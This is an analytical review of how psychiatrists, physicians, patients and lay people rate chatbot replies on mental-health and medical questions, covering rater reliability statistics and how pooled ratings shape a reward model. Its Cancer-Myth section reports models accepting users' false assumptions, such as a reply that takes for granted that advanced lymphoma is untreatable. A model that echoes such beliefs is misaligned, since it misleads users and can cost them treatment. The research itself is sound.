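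Three psychiatrists are weak evidence for this argument. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so its effect can't be separated from that person's rating habits. None of them rated the same response twice, so it is unclear how consistent each one was. They were also interviewed after rating the responses and may have been justifying their ratings in hindsight. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the three were unusual, but the poll doesn't show whether competing outlooks caused the disagreement.

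### Leniency

Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But alpha can be negative even when raters agree completely about which responses are better. Suppose two psychiatrists score four replies, and one of them is always two points stricter:

| Reply | Lenient psychiatrist | Strict psychiatrist |
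|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |

Jafari and colleagues used the absolute-agreement version of the ICC, which counts the constant gap against the raters. The replies differ with a variance of 0.67 and the gap adds a variance of 2, which gives

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{0.67}{0.67 + 2} = 0.25.$$

Alpha, calculated from squared differences, is −0.17. Both figures are well within the range of the real results. But both psychiatrists rank the replies in the same order, so their preference data are identical despite the two-point gap in their scores. The gap matters only if the developer compares scores from different people, because the lenient psychiatrist's 3 for reply 1 would then tie with the strict psychiatrist's 3 for reply 4.

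*PsyEvo* (2026), which presents a counselling agent, similarly warns that low agreement among its own raters does not by itself show whether each rater ranks the competing systems consistently.

Constant differences in leniency account for a good deal of the disagreement among the three psychiatrists. If they had differed only by a fixed amount on each factor, their scores would have been about 0.32 points from the mean for each response, but the actual distance was about 0.52. For boundaries, a rough calculation from the published means and score distributions suggests that ignoring these constant differences would raise the ICC from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still poor. On active listening, the psychiatrists' means were within 0.4 points of one another, so leniency explains very little of the low ICC.

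Psychiatrist C's boundaries scores are an extreme case, because 332 of the 360 were a 2. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A scored 4. But C also gave a 2 to 89% of the other responses, so A's score made little difference to C's. If a developer turned C's scores into comparisons, about 85% of the pairs would be ties, which show no preference rather than a preference for the response A scored lower. The remaining 28 responses averaged about 3.6, presumably because they included the reminder that C wanted.

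### The harm scales and the range of quality

The paper's descriptions of its harm scales contradict each other. The rubric in the appendix defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, and the methods section also says 5 is the best score on every factor. But the results section treats a high score as more harm. It concludes that C, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the responses as more dangerous and less therapeutic than the others did.

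The rubric is very probably right, since the psychiatrists had its definitions in front of them as they rated. If high scores meant more harm, C's means of 4.73 and 4.78 would imply that almost every response was likely to kill or permanently injure someone. C therefore rated the responses as safer than the other two psychiatrists did, but found them weak on empathy and disclaimers. That opinion is coherent, but it differs from the one the paper describes. It also fits the interview labels less neatly, because the psychiatrist whose harm scores stood out was not the "safety-first" one.

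All three psychiatrists placed most responses towards the safe end of the scale. This alone lowers the ICC, which depends on how much the responses differ as well as on how precisely raters score them. If raters' random errors have a variance of 0.25 (a typical error of half a point) and the true quality of the responses has a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.80. If every response is fairly good and the variance in quality is only 0.1, the same raters get an ICC of 0.29.

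In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), experts who had long worked together rated the overall quality of six counselling sessions. Their scores were within a point of each other 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.24, which the paper attributes to the narrow range of the sessions.

Low reliability still matters when the responses span a narrow range of quality. A developer improving a chatbot that is already decent has to choose between similarly good responses, and the psychiatrists' ratings gave little guidance there. The case against averaging the ratings is strongest if the psychiatrists also ranked those responses differently. The published coefficients can't show how often they did, but comparing each psychiatrist's scores for pairs of answers to the same prompt would.

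### A rubric of safe and unsafe behaviours

The rubric's wording may have added to the disagreement about boundaries. Level 2 combines "no disclaimer" with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, while level 4 requires a clear role statement and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A response that refers the user to a doctor, makes no diagnosis and has no disclaimer fits neither level. A and C each had to decide which part of the definition mattered more.

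Clinicians agreed much more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a study of the chatbot safety test VERA-MH. The test's 30-item form asks about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave a working 24-hour crisis contact. The answers determine a rating for each of five dimensions: "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations.

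| | Jafari and colleagues | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists chosen for their different backgrounds | Six psychologists, counsellors and family therapists from one company |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after each 30 conversations |
| Material | Single responses about many conditions | Conversations of up to 20 turns, focused on suicide risk |
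| Task | Score quality and harm from 1 to 5 | Identify listed behaviours |
| Alpha, all ratings together | 0.147 | 0.77 |

The two studies differ in almost every way, so the rubric can't fully explain why the VERA-MH clinicians agreed more. They shared an employer, Spring Health, and probably its policies on suicide risk. Feedback between rounds may have kept their ratings consistent. The conversations they rated also varied more in quality, which made agreement easier. They rated 31% "best practice" and 24% "high potential for harm".

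Combining the five dimensions may have raised the VERA-MH figure too. More than half of the ratings for confirming a user's risk were "high potential for harm", compared with fewer than 1% of those for supportive conversation. Clinicians who knew only that chatbots do badly on one dimension and well on another would show some agreement in the combined figure, even if they couldn't distinguish between conversations. The paper's estimates for single dimensions varied and were less precise.

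Still, the rubric removed at least one source of conflict by classifying failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Psychiatrists A and C could both follow that rule while disagreeing about whether it is a good one. The rating drew on guidelines and on comments from clinicians, developers and people with lived experience of suicidal thoughts, among others.

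The three clinicians were unanimous on 75% of ratings. In the most common disagreement between two of them, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The most serious failing determines the whole rating for a dimension, so two clinicians who disagree about one item, such as whether the chatbot properly addressed a user's reluctance to seek help, can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

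A better test of the rubric would keep the same raters and change only the task. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chatbots handle suicide and self-harm, offers a rougher comparison. Clinicians' turn-by-turn safety labels for conversations were too unreliable to use, but when three clinicians judged whether a chatbot's final reply met specific yes-or-no criteria, their pairwise kappa was 0.64. This fits the idea that narrower questions produce more agreement, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two tasks also covered different amounts of the conversation.

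The clinicians agreed least about whether a reply recognised the user's distress, partly because the criteria didn't specify whether the reply had to name the distress or could show understanding in some other way. Clearer wording might well fix that, but another clinician might have chosen different criteria. In *DistressBench*, the clinician who wrote a conversation also revised a machine-drafted list of criteria for it and set their importance, and other people then reviewed the result. The kappa of 0.64 shows that clinicians can agree about whether a reply met the listed criteria, but Rein and colleagues have only weak evidence that the resulting scores match clinicians' overall judgment of whether a reply is adequate.

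A tighter rubric therefore resolves disagreements caused by vague wording, but where raters disagree about good care, it has them apply the written rule instead of their own judgement. This may be sensible for a suicide test, since people can inspect and criticise a written rule more easily than a psychiatrist's habits. The higher alpha does not show that clinicians now agree about what the rule should be.

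### High agreement on broad questions

Clinicians can agree without a detailed checklist. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) recruited 100 American mental-health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from the therapy forum that Wang and colleagues also used. Each question had one answer from a therapist and three from language models, and the same five professionals rated all four, mostly on broad five-point scales such as overall quality and empathy. Alpha was 0.82 for overall quality, 0.83 for empathy, 0.82 for specificity, 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.72 for toxicity.

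These figures seem to contradict the results for the three psychiatrists, who also rated empathy on a five-point scale and had an alpha just below zero, but the answers in *CounselBench* differed far more obviously. Llama 3.3 averaged 4.29 for overall quality, compared with 2.60 for the forum's therapists, and about a third of GPT-4's answers were refusals that referred the user to a professional. Raters of any outlook can easily mark down a refusal when it appears next to a long, warm answer. Li and colleagues also calculated alpha separately for each question, using only four answers each time, and then averaged the results.

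Those figures leave out the most contentious topic, which is whether an answer gave advice that only a licensed professional should give. Raters were asked about this too, and it is close to the boundaries factor, but Li and colleagues didn't calculate alpha for it. They found that professionals with different amounts of experience answered the question differently, and that the quarter who spent the most time on the task marked more sentences as medical advice. Ratings may therefore depend on a rater's effort as well as the rater's beliefs.

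There is much less public evidence about companies' own ratings. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses about serious mental-health situations. They agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. These figures aren't corrected for chance agreement. Kappa, which makes that correction, would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians considered half of the responses undesirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they considered a fifth undesirable. OpenAI doesn't report what share they considered undesirable.

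The clinicians also found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Disagreement doesn't necessarily undermine this comparison, because a clinician who is strict with both models can still tell which one does better. But if some clinicians dislike a change that others welcome, such as more frequent referrals, the size of the measured improvement depends on the mix of clinicians.

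### What an expert label records

The label "experts rated this response safe" can mean that the response follows a written rule, as in VERA-MH, in which case the label has authority only if the rule does. It can also be an estimate of what most clinicians would say, but three people give a poor estimate when opinions are divided. Two-to-one votes decided a quarter of the VERA-MH ratings, and replacing one clinician could have reversed many of them. A label from one psychiatrist, or from several with the same outlook, represents that outlook and should be named after it.

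Many datasets don't show why clinicians disagree. Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, had two people with psychiatric training rate 4,500 responses, then combined their scores. The average safety score was 4.89 out of 5. The paper's results don't show how often the two raters agreed, and because nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, even a low intraclass correlation would have been hard to interpret.

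Developers' reports would be more informative if they included each clinician's ratings, the exact instructions, and how often the clinicians preferred the same response. Developers should also separate judgments about what a response contains from judgments about how much it matters. For example, clinicians can check whether Response B tells the user that it comes from an AI, and they should nearly always agree. They may disagree about whether it needs to, so the most accurate label for that judgment may be the share of clinicians who think it does.

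## How physicians, patients and the public rate medical advice

Medical questions have a right answer more often than questions about the tone of a reply, on which a psychiatrist and a user can disagree without either being wrong. Researchers can therefore check whether lay raters trust correct medical advice more than incorrect advice, and whether people who get good advice act on it.

### Lay ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

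For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and used GPT-3 to generate a second answer to each. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 under a slightly different title. GPT-3, released in 2020, is far weaker than current models, so the results are evidence about raters rather than about the accuracy of AI advice today.

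Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate. A "yes" earned three points, a "maybe" two and a "no" one. The 56% of answers that earned at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as accurate, and the rest as inaccurate. The researchers then selected 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 doctors' answers for three experiments. Each experiment had about 100 online participants, who read ten questions and answers.

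In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50 to 53% of the time, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing where they came from:

| Lay rating | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
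| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

The accurate AI answers did significantly better than the doctors' on the first four measures, and the inaccurate ones did at least as well as the doctors'. People were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of advice, with no statistically significant differences.

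Lay raters trusted the accurate AI answers slightly more than the inaccurate ones, by 0.2 points, but individual ratings varied by about a point. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of an accurate answer would be higher than a random rating of an inaccurate one only about 56% of the time. Preference data of that quality would teach a reward model very little about accuracy. People might do better if they compared two answers to the same question side by side, which they didn't do here.

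One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 answered that it might, but wasn't guaranteed to. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer sounds careful, and nothing in it would alert a reader without medical training to the problem.

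The doctors' ratings were probably low partly because of how they wrote. Several of their answers contain typos, unexplained abbreviations or half-finished sentences, and participants found them harder to understand. Length can't explain the gap, because the doctors' answers averaged 47 words and the two sets of AI answers 44 and 40.

"Inaccurate" is also too strong a word for what the scoring shows. An answer could count as inaccurate without any physician calling it wrong, because three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" add up to nine points. Some of the bad advice that participants were willing to follow may have been vague or incomplete rather than dangerous.

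### Knowing who wrote the answer

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to be told that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but participants trusted accurate AI answers labeled "Doctor" more than those with either of the other labels. The label had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers. Shekar and colleagues suggest that a trusted source and an accurate answer reinforce each other. That goes beyond the evidence, because the label's effect may be the same size for accurate and inaccurate answers even if it was significant only for accurate ones, especially with only about 33 people per label.

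Physicians seemed to react more strongly. Three of the original four, who knew which answers were GPT-3's, rated them less accurate and less complete than the doctors' answers. Six others who did not know the source found no significant difference. If knowing the source caused this gap, it probably also affected the original accuracy judgments, and some of the "inaccurate" answers that lay people trusted may have been better than their label. But the two groups were different people, and one physician who dislikes vague answers could account for much of the gap in a group of three.

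*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* compared ratings from the same physicians in two conditions. The physicians first put 25 clinical dilemmas to language models, knowing which model they were using, and later rated answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Their median scores were similar in the two conditions (p = 0.90), although they rated different answers in each. Their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature the answers cited, so a physician's overall rating cannot replace a fact-check by a physician.

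Knowing who wrote a reply also affects how patients rate it. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people about replies to patients' messages. Respondents preferred the AI's replies to human-written ones by 0.30 points out of 5, but were less satisfied with the AI's replies when they learned that an AI had written them.

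Hiding an answer's source from raters makes sense when a developer wants to train a chatbot on the content of its answers. It is less suitable for predicting user satisfaction, because chatbot users know that a machine is answering.

### Different questions for different groups

Several studies from 2026 collected ratings from both physicians and lay people or patients. Most of them asked the two groups different things.

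In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots answer 30 posts from a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five physicians and ten lay people, mostly in their twenties, rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Rating | ChatGPT 5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
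| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians distinguished between the chatbots while lay people found them all about equally good, but the table doesn't support this well. Lay raters saw a clear difference in whether an answer gave steps they could take, and they ranked the chatbots in the same order as the physicians did for accuracy. Physicians saw almost no difference in logical consistency. The differences between the chatbots' ratings depended at least as much on what raters were asked to judge as on who the raters were.

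These scores therefore can't show whether the groups disagree. A physician who finds an answer incomplete and a student who finds it easy to read may both be right, and the student might also have called it incomplete if asked. The results do suggest that the qualities they rated conflict, since the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand.

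Neither group was very consistent. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.49 for the average of five physicians and 0.50 for the average of ten lay people. This implies an ICC of about 0.16 for one physician and 0.09 for one lay person, so ratings from a single person in either group would be mostly noise.

*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) also had experts and patients rate different qualities. Experts rated accuracy, style and precision, while patients rated trust, comprehensibility and emotional tone. The texts included doctors' original answers and versions that language models had rewritten in plainer language. For answers from an online consultation service, patients gave GPT-5's rewrites 4.95 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.60 for the doctors' originals. Experts gave the rewrites only 3.00 for accuracy, compared with 5.00 for the originals.

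The expert scores of 3.00 for the rewrites have a standard deviation of 2.83, which is exactly what one score of 1 and one score of 5 would produce. Most of the other expert scores also look like averages of two ratings, so there may have been only two experts, who disagreed almost completely about the rewrites. It is therefore unclear whether experts consider the rewrites less accurate, which would be alarming because patients trust them more. The paper also calls its expert assessment "simulated" in one place and human in others. Barone and colleagues stress that no model surpassed the doctors on the experts' criteria, but none could have, because the doctors' answers had received the maximum score.

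Experts gave the highest possible marks to both the doctors' consultation answers and explanations from American government health websites, but patients rated the consultation answers 4.70 for comprehensibility and the website explanations 2.10. Patients may have found the consultation answers so much clearer because each was written for one person with a problem.

In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), five people with a medical background and five without rated simplified answers about diabetes. The two groups trusted the answers almost equally (4.00 and 4.02), but those with a medical background rated them much lower for ease of understanding (3.50 against 4.78). They almost certainly didn't find the answers harder to follow than the others did. The paper suggests that they found the answers under-informative. If so, they used the ease-of-understanding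 scale to report a different complaint, and the two groups were answering different questions on the same form.

*A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* had patients and physicians rank several systems. Both groups most often put Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last. The five physicians agreed poorly on individual scores (ICC 0.109), yet they put Gemini first in 63% of their rankings. Raters who disagree on scores can still identify a clear winner, which helps a developer choosing between very different products but is less helpful to one training a reward model, which has to learn from much finer differences.

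### Replies to patients' messages

Many American clinics let patients write to their doctors through a website, and some now use AI to draft the replies. This lets researchers compare the drafts patients like with the drafts clinicians are willing to send.

*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI and clinician replies to 59 messages from Stanford's patient records. Six clinicians rated the replies for information quality and empathy, and 30 lay people rated how satisfied they were with them. Satisfaction averaged 3.96 for the AI's replies and 3.05 for the clinicians'.

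Reply length is the clearest sign of what the lay raters valued. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, or two or three sentences, while the AI's averaged 1,471. The raters were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, but length made no significant difference to how satisfied they were with the AI's. People seem to want a reply long enough to deal with their question, but not as long as possible. The clinicians may have agreed but not had time to write more.

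Kim and colleagues also report that lay satisfaction did not always match the clinicians' ratings, because lay people were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology replies while clinicians rated its endocrinology replies highest. But lay satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference well within the margin of error. The lay raters also saw only the AI system that clinicians had rated best, so they could not have preferred one that clinicians rated lower.

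*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, describes a study by Armbruster and colleagues in which ChatGPT's answers scored 4.04 for usefulness and physicians' answers 2.98. It also covers an earlier study by Ayers and colleagues, in which health professionals rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of physicians' answers. Patients and professionals therefore both seem to prefer full, polite replies to hurried ones. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reports that 13 of 15 studies found higher empathy ratings for AI, but cautions that they relied on proxy raters, who were judging empathy towards someone else.

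Clinicians are more critical when they have to send the reply themselves. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a trial in which clinicians used only 20% of AI drafts on average and complained about their tone, relevance and accuracy. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in such trials nearly always had to edit the drafts they used, and the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies.

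This doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians undervalue long replies. A clinician knows the patient's history and can see that a paragraph about diet is unnecessary for someone who got the same advice last week. A lay rater who sees only the message may consider that paragraph thorough. The clinician is also responsible for any mistake. To find out whether patients value something that clinicians don't, researchers would have to show both groups the same draft and medical history and ask whether the draft should be shorter.

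A developer can't treat one clinician's edits as the correct version. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compared several clinicians' replies to the same messages. For most messages, every clinician showed empathy, asked about symptoms and gave practical information such as how to book an appointment. But some pairs of clinicians wrote much more similar replies than others.

Patients sometimes recognize weak medical advice. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. When the message asked for general information, the panel found the chatbot as trustworthy as the physicians. When the message called for a medical decision, 49% of the panel's ratings of the chatbot's replies were in the two lowest categories for trust, compared with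 7% for the physicians' replies. The panel also found the chatbot's replies to these messages less complete. The difference in trust is much larger than the one Shekar and colleagues found between accurate and inaccurate answers. Patients may find it easier to notice that a reply avoids a decision than that it makes the wrong one.

### Mistakes that patients share

Patients find it particularly hard to notice an error in an answer when they made the same error in their question. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three cancer specialists to rate answers to 25 questions from a cancor support website. The specialists rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers 4.13 out of 5 and the site's social workers' answers 3.20, but they noticed that the models often accepted false assumptions in the questions.

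For example, a user writes that their mother has advanced lymphoma and that friends say nobody will treat it, and asks what to expect. The model replies kindly and explains palliative care. Some advanced lymphomas are curable, so the reply could lead the family to give up on treatment that might save the mother's life. The user would probably still rate it as compassionate and helpful. Like the reply that agrees with a user that their sister is selfish, this one accepts what the user believes, but here a specialist can say with some confidence that the belief is false.

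Zhu and colleagues then built a test of 585 questions with false assumptions, all checked by physicians. No model corrected more than 30% of them. The figure is a poor estimate of how often current chatbots make this mistake with ordinary questions, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers deliberately kept questions that a model got wrong.

No patients rated these answers. People who have recovered from advanced lymphoma know from experience that treatment can work, so their view of the reply about palliative care might be closer to the specialist's than to that of the person asking.

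### Criteria written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, replaces overall ratings with lists of specific criteria. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something a response should not do. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

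OpenAI also released two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard contains conversations that models handled badly, and HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria that several physicians had endorsed. OpenAI reported that its model agreed with physicians on whether a response met these criteria about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the model, but it also means physicians sometimes disagreed, even about criteria chosen for their broad support. A criterion outside the consensus set may reflect one physician's idea of a good answer.

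Two raters can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) used HealthBench and another dataset to test whether language models and clinicians identify the same omission when they both call an answer incomplete. If the model flags a missing dosage and the clinician flags a missing warning, their verdicts match, but a chatbot trained on the model's verdict may learn to add the dosage rather than the warning.

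Some invented criteria for the antidepressant message can illustrate what patients could contribute. Response C is a new reply that repeats Response B and adds that numbness is a known side effect worth raising with the prescriber.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about withdrawal symptoms | 8 | no | yes | yes |
| Suggests calling the prescriber | 7 | no | yes | yes |
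| Offers another explanation for the sister's anger | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Takes the user's side against the sister | −5 | yes | no | no |
| Score on these criteria | | −28% | 100% | 100% |
| *Added by a former patient:* treats the numbness as a real reason to stop | 6 | no | no | yes |
| Score with the added criterion | | −21% | 75% | 100% |

Responses B and C tie on the physicians' criteria, so training a chatbot on those scores does not reward it for mentioning the numbness. The former patient's criterion breaks the tie without changing what the physicians said about withdrawal. A physician could also have written that criterion, but might not have thought of it.

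Patients could also point out when a criterion doesn't work as intended, for example if a reply that opens by recommending professional help feels dismissive. Some patient-written criteria would conflict with the physicians' list, though. Someone who wants a reply that doesn't mention doctors at all wants the opposite of what the physicians reward, and whose view prevails would then depend on each criterion's points.

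### From good answers to good decisions

An answer that meets every criterion may still not help the person who reads it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Participants imagined themselves in medical scenarios, such as having a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

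Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models' answers included at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%.

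The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

The conversations show where the information got lost:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
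| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The first loss occurred because participants left out necessary information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The second occurred because participants often left a relevant condition out of their answer even after the model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

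The models made mistakes as well. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Ratings of single answers could easily miss these problems. A physician might give a good mark to a reply that lists meningitis among three possibilities, and a lay rater might find the same reply clear and trustworthy, but neither rating would measure whether a frightened person would choose the right possibility and go to hospital. Simulated users did not solve the problem either. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results for each scenario hardly predicted the real ones.

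The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms and making one recommendation stand out. Bean and colleagues did not collect ratings of the replies, so the trial can't show whether physicians' or lay people's ratings would have predicted decisions better. Doctors also set the standard for a good decision. Their unanimous choice between staying at home and calling an ambulance is a much firmer standard than a score out of five for empathy, but it doesn't measure whether a patient recovered.

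Developers could use the same method to settle specific disagreements between raters. If physicians prefer a complete reply about a headache and lay people prefer a shorter one that they find easier to understand, the developer could show each reply to a different random group and count how many people choose the right action. With about 390 people per reply, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 53% in the share who choose correctly. It would take minutes per participant, compared with months for a trial of mental-health replies. Comparing the two groups would show whether the physicians had overrated completeness or the lay raters had mistaken an easy answer for a useful one.

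## What happens when all ratings are pooled into one reward model

A developer may have thousands of ratings from each group without having tested which group's ratings lead to better decisions. The simplest option is to pool them by training one reward model on all the ratings without recording who gave them. When the groups disagree, the model's scores then depend on how many ratings each group happened to supply.

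### A weighted average of the groups

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes pooled data formally. Each rater has their own scores for the responses and chooses between two of them according to the Bradley–Terry model. Each record in the dataset comes from a rater drawn at random. Suppose that group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the ratings and that its members choose A over B with probability $P_g$. The chance that a random record favours A is then

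$$P_{\text{pooled}}(A \succ B) = \sum_g w_g \, P_g(A \succ B).$$

With enough ratings of a pair, the reward model matches this pooled share by learning a score gap of $\ln\big(P_{\text{pooled}}/(1-P_{\text{pooled}})\big)$.

Suppose 60% of lay raters prefer Response A as a reply to the antidepressant message, because it comforts the user and sides with them against the sister. Only 5% of clinicians prefer it, and the rest choose Response B, which warns of withdrawal. If clinicians supply a fifth of the ratings, the share of pooled ratings that favor A is $0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.49$.

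| Clinicians' share of ratings | Pooled preference for A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 18.2% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 49% | −0.04 |
| 50% | 32.5% | −0.73 |
| 100% | 5% | −2.94 |

Lay raters lean towards A, and almost all clinicians choose B. Pooling their ratings gives a preference of 49%, which is close to indifference and matches neither group's view.

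The higher-scoring response changes when the clinician share $c$ crosses about 18.2%, the solution to $0.60(1-c) + 0.05c = 0.5$. Response B scores higher if a contractor supplies 190 clinician ratings per thousand, but Response A does if the contractor can find only 170. With that drop, a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring response would switch from warning the user to comforting them, although nobody had decided that comfort matters more. With reinforcement learning the switch would be less abrupt, because such a small score gap hardly changes how often the chatbot gives each response.

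The developer can choose each group's share of influence by giving some ratings more weight. Counting each clinician's rating four times in the 20% dataset gives the two groups equal influence and lowers the pooled preference for A to 32.5%. Weighting makes the choice explicit, but it doesn't determine which shares are right.

Pooling also averages how often raters choose a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose every lay rater has an underlying score gap of 0.41 in favour of A, and every clinician has one of 2.94 in favour of B. With 15% clinicians, the pooled preference is 51.75% for A, but the average score gap is $0.85 \times 0.41 - 0.15 \times 2.94 \approx -0.10$, which favours B. The average score gap starts to favour B once clinicians supply about 12% of the ratings. Averaging scores is also problematic because it assumes that one point means the same to a clinician as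 to a lay rater.

### How a third response can change the winner

With more than two responses, the outcome also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to the others in the dataset.

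The proof starts from the condition for the lowest loss. If raters compare every pair equally often, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of response $a$ is zero when

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} P_{\text{pooled}}(a \succ c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against the other responses, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the response with more actual wins gets the higher score.

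Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies to another message in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Share choosing it over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Reply A beats each of the others head to head, but B wins more comparisons in total because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, although 60% chose A. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored higher. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the error comes from fitting two opposite rankings to one scale.

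Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If the 60% who favour A falsely ranked C above B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count. The weakness matters most when raters care about the result, as members of an affected community might.

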